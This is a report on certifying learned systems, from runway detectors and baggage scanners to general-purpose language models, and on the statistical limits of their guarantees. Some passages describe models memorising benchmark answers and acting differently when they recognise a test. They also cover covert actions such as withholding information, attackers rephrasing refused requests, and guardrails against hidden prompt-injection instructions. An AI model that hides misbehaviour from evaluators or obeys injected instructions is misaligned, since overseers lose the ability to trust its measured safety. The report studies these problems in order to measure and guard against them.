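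Daedalean aims for development assurance level C, which Durand and colleagues assign to a missed runway in their illustration. The audits follow the pattern for conventional software, in which authorities review the plans, then the development, then the verification and finally the complete evidence. After two audits, the authorities have normally reviewed the plans and the development but not the verification results.

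In January 2026, the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. The announcement calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, product or authority, so it is not evidence that the traffic detector has been approved.

Merlin (2026), an American company that develops autonomous flight systems, reported in August 2026 that it had completed the third audit stage for a system that includes learned language processing. It also reported concluding an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant will show compliance when existing rules don't fit a new technology. Neither step means the system has been approved. At the same time, Merlin announced a New Zealand certificate that allows its engineers to approve certain design changes, but this certificate concerns the organisation rather than any learned model.

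Approval has come sooner in airport security. SeeTrue (2026) announced in January that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified its AI software for finding prohibited items in baggage scans. The software had received a Dutch national certificate in April 2025. It went through the conference's common evaluation programme, and the approval covers its use with two named scanner models. This resembles the scheme of Nessler and colleagues, in which an independent body tests a finished product for a narrowly defined use.

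SeeTrue's announcement doesn't give the detection rate, false alarm rate or number of test bags, so outsiders can't calculate what the test established. These numbers matter because the approval supports a procedure in which operators see a bag's image only when the software raises an alarm. If the software misses an item, no operator looks at the image.

Baggage screening is well suited to testing because testers can pack the bags themselves, so they know the correct answer for each one, and can scan many in a day. But a random sample of test bags gives no limit on how often the software will miss an item that a smuggler has disguised.

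## Applying the framework to general-purpose language models

A runway detector and a baggage scanner each have one task, so developers can define in advance what counts as an error. A general-purpose language model has no fixed task. It may translate a menu, write a program or advise someone about chest pain, and its developers can't know what the next user will want. Each of the four guarantees depends on something that a fixed task provides.

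### The four guarantees without a fixed task

The data guarantee starts from an ODD divided into regions. For a chatbot, the domain is any text that a person can type, so developers have no list of regions to cover and no target proportions. The operating distribution also depends on the model. An airline's choice of detector doesn't change the weather at an airport, but people ask language models for programs because the models have become good at writing them, and attackers rephrase refused requests until one works. Requests collected from last year's model therefore may not represent how people will use a newer one.

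Developers of leading models also keep much of their training data secret. Training data need not be representative, but a certifier has to know what they contain to confirm that the test questions were new to the model.

The learning guarantee is available in a limited form, since some generalisation bounds for language models are no longer vacuous. These bounds limit the average loss per token on text like the training text, but a low average loss doesn't show that the model's advice about chest pain, for example, is correct. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, so a bound for the earlier training doesn't cover the deployed model.

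A performance guarantee needs a definition of error. A program can check a sum, but somebody has to judge a summary or advice. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation substitutes something a computer can decide, such as a list of forbidden words or another model's rating. Mistakes in these judgments limit what a test can show, as wrong labels do.

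The robustness guarantee needs a distance between inputs, and the amount of text changed is a poor measure of it. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a question adds two letters and reverses the right answer, while translating the question into French changes almost every word but should not change the answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

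Researchers can still certify robustness to edits they can count. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to the detection of harmful prompts, and covers attackers who change a limited number of tokens or add a suffix. The method uses a million random samples for each prompt. The experiments used 50 prompts per configuration and took about two weeks on eight processors. The certificate does not cover attackers who rewrite the whole prompt.

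*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) doesn't need a distance because it limits the probability of a particular reply for every possible prompt, including an attacker's. Suppose a tax adviser's chatbot has at most a one in ten billion chance of producing a given bomb recipe, word for word. The recipe could have a trillion wordings. If each had the same limit, the limit on producing the recipe in any wording would be their sum, 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In practice the method therefore evaluates its limits on a sample of off-topic texts, which can't cover every wording.

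### Test questions in the training data

The binomial bound assumes that the test examples had no influence on the model. Public tests of language models often break this assumption because they are posted on the internet, where developers collect training text.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. The benchmark contains 500 real bugs from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and passes if its own fix satisfies tests it hasn't seen. The original programmers' fixes are public.

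To look for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

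Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The test can no longer rule out memory as the cause of that rise, though this doesn't prove that memory caused it.

If a model has memorised some of the test answers, the bound can fall below its true risk. Suppose a model fails on 20% of new problems but has memorised the answers to half of a 500-problem test. It will make about 50 errors, so the exact upper bound on its risk will be 12.5% at 95% confidence. A test ten times as long with the same share of memorised problems would lower the bound to 10.7%, even further below the true 20%. The confidence level accounts only for chance in which problems are sampled, and the bound is too low here because of memorisation.

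The audit found faulty scoring as well. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed to solve. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them:

| Defect | Share of the 138 problems |
| --- | --- |
| The tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
| The tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
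| Other defects | 5.1% |

The auditors chose difficult problems, so the rate for the whole test is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other problem honestly and failed these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already close to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now marks the test as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

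OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The top score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test too. Any public test is likely to follow the same pattern, which is why Nessler and colleagues want test examples drawn after training.

### Models that recognise a test

The binomial bound also assumes that test examples come from the operating distribution, so the measured error rate can be misleading even when the test is entirely new to the model. If something about the examples reveals that they are a test, and the model behaves better when it detects this, then the measured error rate applies only to tests.

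In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. They also checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be undergoing an evaluation. During one experimental training run, the share of cases with such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also gives causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested than when they don't.

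Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the test cases, testers will measure 0.79%, an error that a cautious certifier could allow for. If it recognises 95% of them, testers will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. The model's written reasoning gives an incomplete count of the tests it recognises, because the model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

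If a model can tell a test from real use, there is a distribution shift between the two. If it could always tell them apart, the total variation distance between them would be 1, and the bound for shifted distributions would allow any error rate in real use. A longer test doesn't help, because the extra examples contain the same signs that they belong to a test.

Testers can make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested by replaying real requests from users who have agreed to this. This works for questions and answers, but it is much harder for a model that sends emails or operates a company's computers. Testers can't let such a model do real damage, so they have to imitate the company, and the model may detect the imitation.

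### Certifying one narrow use

Many of these difficulties disappear if a developer restricts the model to one task. Suppose an airline uses a language model to sort pilots' safety reports into 12 categories. The operating distribution is the reports that the airline receives, and a safety officer can decide the right category for each one. If the model makes 20 errors on 1,000 randomly chosen new reports, the same calculation as for the runway detector shows that its risk is at most 2.9% at 95% confidence.

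Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify a use of this kind in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. A guardrail is a filter that blocks dangerous inputs to or outputs from another AI system. Their guardrail is an ordinary language model instructed to answer "block" or "allow". They look for the instruction that lets through the most harmless traffic while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a limit.

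The simpler of the two methods generates 20 candidate instructions, tries each on a separate set of labelled examples, and calculates the exact bound with the permitted error divided by 20. The other method writes new instructions in response to earlier results. This would ordinarily invalidate the test set, as it does when developers reuse one, so the method reveals only coarse answers about the set and stops after a fixed number of them.

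The table gives the second method's results for GPT-5.4 mini on BIPIA, a collection of documents, some with hidden instructions from an attacker. Each limit holds with 90% confidence.

| Permitted rate of missed attacks | Missed on fresh examples | Harmless documents allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None set, original instruction | 38% | 93% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

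The limits held on fresh examples in every setting where a method certified an instruction. The simpler method certified no instructions in four of its 12 settings for this kind of attack.

These limits are very loose by aviation's standards. With 20 candidates and 90% confidence, a guardrail that misses nothing needs only 51 attacks to certify a limit of 10%, but about 53,000 for a limit of one in 10,000. Those attacks would have to be drawn independently from the attacks the guardrail will meet, but attackers change their methods. Jawad and colleagues state that a different mix of attacks, users or models can void the certificate, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. In a test outside the guarantee, they allowed one such attacker up to 100 attempts per example. Encouragingly, the strictest certified instruction for an older model missed at most 7%, while two instructions from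 ordinary optimisers reached 80%.

A certificate for one task doesn't transfer to another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets a model answer only when its stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the question on. With a permitted error rate of 20%, three combinations of model and task obtained a certificate. With 10%, none did; the calibration set was too small to certify even the combination with a measured error rate of 8.1%. One model's error rate was almost 50% when it used the threshold from a set of science questions on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

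### Certificates for families of prompts

Instead of certifying one job, researchers can define a family of prompts and draw from it at random. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, offer a programming language for this. In their driving example, a program chooses whether a barrier blocks the road, a simulator draws the scene, and a model that accepts images answers a question about it. With 200 scenes per combination, the exact method gave these 95% confidence intervals for the rate of correct answers:

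| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's sharp drop in performance in rain a critical safety risk. The statistics are sound, but the interpretation depends on what counts as correct. A turn was always possible in these scenes, so only "yes" counted as correct. In the failure they print, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because visibility was poor, which might be reasonable advice. LLaVA said a road was clear despite a barrier in plain view, yet each reply counts as one error. Both models also did better on the stopping question in rain, which suggests that rain made them more cautious in general.

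A test with one reply per prompt can miss dangerous replies that are possible but uncommon. BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, examines the whole distribution of replies to a prompt:

1. It starts with limits of 0 and 1 on the probability of an acceptable reply.
2. It takes the most probable unfinished reply and asks the model for the probability of every possible next token.
3. When a reply is complete, it applies the test for acceptability and adjusts the limits.
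4. It stops when no remaining reply has more than a small probability, or when its computing budget runs out.

Suppose the model has a 15% chance of replying with a private email address. Once BEAVER finds that reply, it establishes that the probability of an acceptable reply is at most 85%, whatever the other possible replies are. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if this probability is below 90%.

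The evaluation used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, combining ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. It covered five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, at least 42% of the prompts about private email addresses were risky, with 95% confidence. For toxic language, the lower limit was lowest for one model, at 14%, and between 83% and 90% for three others.

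These certificates are better at proving that a prompt is risky than that it is safe. When the smallest model completed computer code, BEAVER found 103 prompts risky and 54 safe, and left 143 undecided. If all the undecided prompts were risky, the share of risky prompts in the family could be as high as 86%. The replies were no longer than 32 tokens, about two sentences, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a model that its developer keeps private.

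The certificate also depends on how the system chooses tokens. When Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER on a similar privacy task, the limits on one model's share of acceptable replies averaged 52% and 76%. A test of single replies with the model's default settings gave 94% to 99%. An operator who changes those settings therefore needs a new certificate.

Long conversations weaken guarantees further. If a model has at least a 99% probability of staying safe in each turn, whatever came before, its guaranteed probability of staying safe for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by grouping turns into types and working out which sequences of types can occur.

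### Estimating rare outputs

A model that answers a billion requests a day and gives a harmful reply to one in a million will give 1,000 harmful replies a day. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why ordinary sampling can't measure such rates. When the probability of a harmful reply is far below one in *n*, a sample of *n* replies almost always contains none, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one in a hundred billion billion.

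Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, tried the exact bound on single prompts with a small budget of 1,000 tokens. They saw no harmful replies, and the upper limits on the probability of one ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. Their own method searches for harmful replies and adds up their exact probabilities, which gives a lower limit that is certain. For one prompt, the two methods together place the probability between about 1.3 in a million and 10%.

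Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. But the method doesn't give an upper limit on the probability. If the original model gives some kind of harmful reply that the altered model almost never gives, the estimate will probably be too low.

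Testing a model on a single reply per request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, the reply was harmful for 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random replies per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. The 74% figure depends heavily on the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

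Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely a model is to reply harmfully to the worst request it will meet in service (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). They measure the probability *p* of a harmful reply to each test request, and find that −ln *p* for the worst request falls by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose *p* is one in 100 million for the worst of 100 requests and one in a million for the worst of 1,000, so that −ln *p* falls by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, *p* will be about one in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000 requests.

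Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but they rely on a pattern in the ten worst test requests and have no confidence level. They also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, which is the hardest assumption to defend for a general-purpose model.

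### Bounded uses, formal proofs and the physical world

The evidence so far favours restricting guarantees to bounded uses, as Nessler and colleagues do by requiring a written procedure for drawing random examples. The best objection is that this leaves out the cases people worry about most. A certificate for sorting safety reports doesn't stop the same model from helping someone make a weapon, and even a safety report can contain hidden instructions.

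The airline can address the second point by programming its software to accept only the 12 category names. Ordinary code enforces this limit whatever the model produces, so an attacker could cause a wrong category but nothing worse. An open-ended chatbot can't be restricted in this way, so a certifier who takes this position has to refuse it a certificate. The refusal is consistent, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless it has consequences.

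In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and others aim to get stronger guarantees by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

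For example, a language model might write the control program for an insulin pump. The world model would be equations for how insulin lowers blood sugar, with parameter ranges that cover different patients. The specification would be that blood sugar never falls below a stated level. A verifier would check a proof that the program meets the specification for every patient within those ranges. The hospital would reject any program without such a proof, so nobody would have to trust the language model or know how it was trained.

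One objection is that "do no harm" is harder to specify than a minimum blood sugar level, and a system can satisfy a formal rule while defeating its purpose. For example, an insulin pump that never delivers insulin would never cause low blood sugar. Supporters can reply that engineers already write specifications for dangerous equipment and add requirements when they find such gaps, in this case a maximum blood sugar level. That reply works for a pump but is much less convincing for a system that gives advice on any subject.

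Sceptics make the more fundamental objection that a proof applies only to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Bensalem and colleagues reject deterministic guarantees for a similar reason. The equations may not describe a patient with a fever, who could lose consciousness even though the proof is valid. The verifier removes the uncertainty about the program, but the world model still has to be tested, and showing that its equations fail on at most one day of use in a billion would be as impractical as testing to aviation's strictest limit.

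The best answer to the sceptics is that their objection applies to every engineering calculation, and those calculations still help engineers design bridges. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Doctors can read the model's equations but not a network's parameters, and evidence for the equations supports every later program that relies on them. A proof therefore narrows the remaining question and makes it easier to examine, though it can't settle it.

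How much smaller depends on the subject. The effects of a chatbot's advice depend on what its readers do next, and no one has equations for that. At the other extreme, a language model can write a program together with a proof that the program never reads memory outside its allotted space. The world model is then the definition of the programming language, which people wrote and can state exactly. The proof still relies on the compiler and the processor, but engineers have long experience of checking both.
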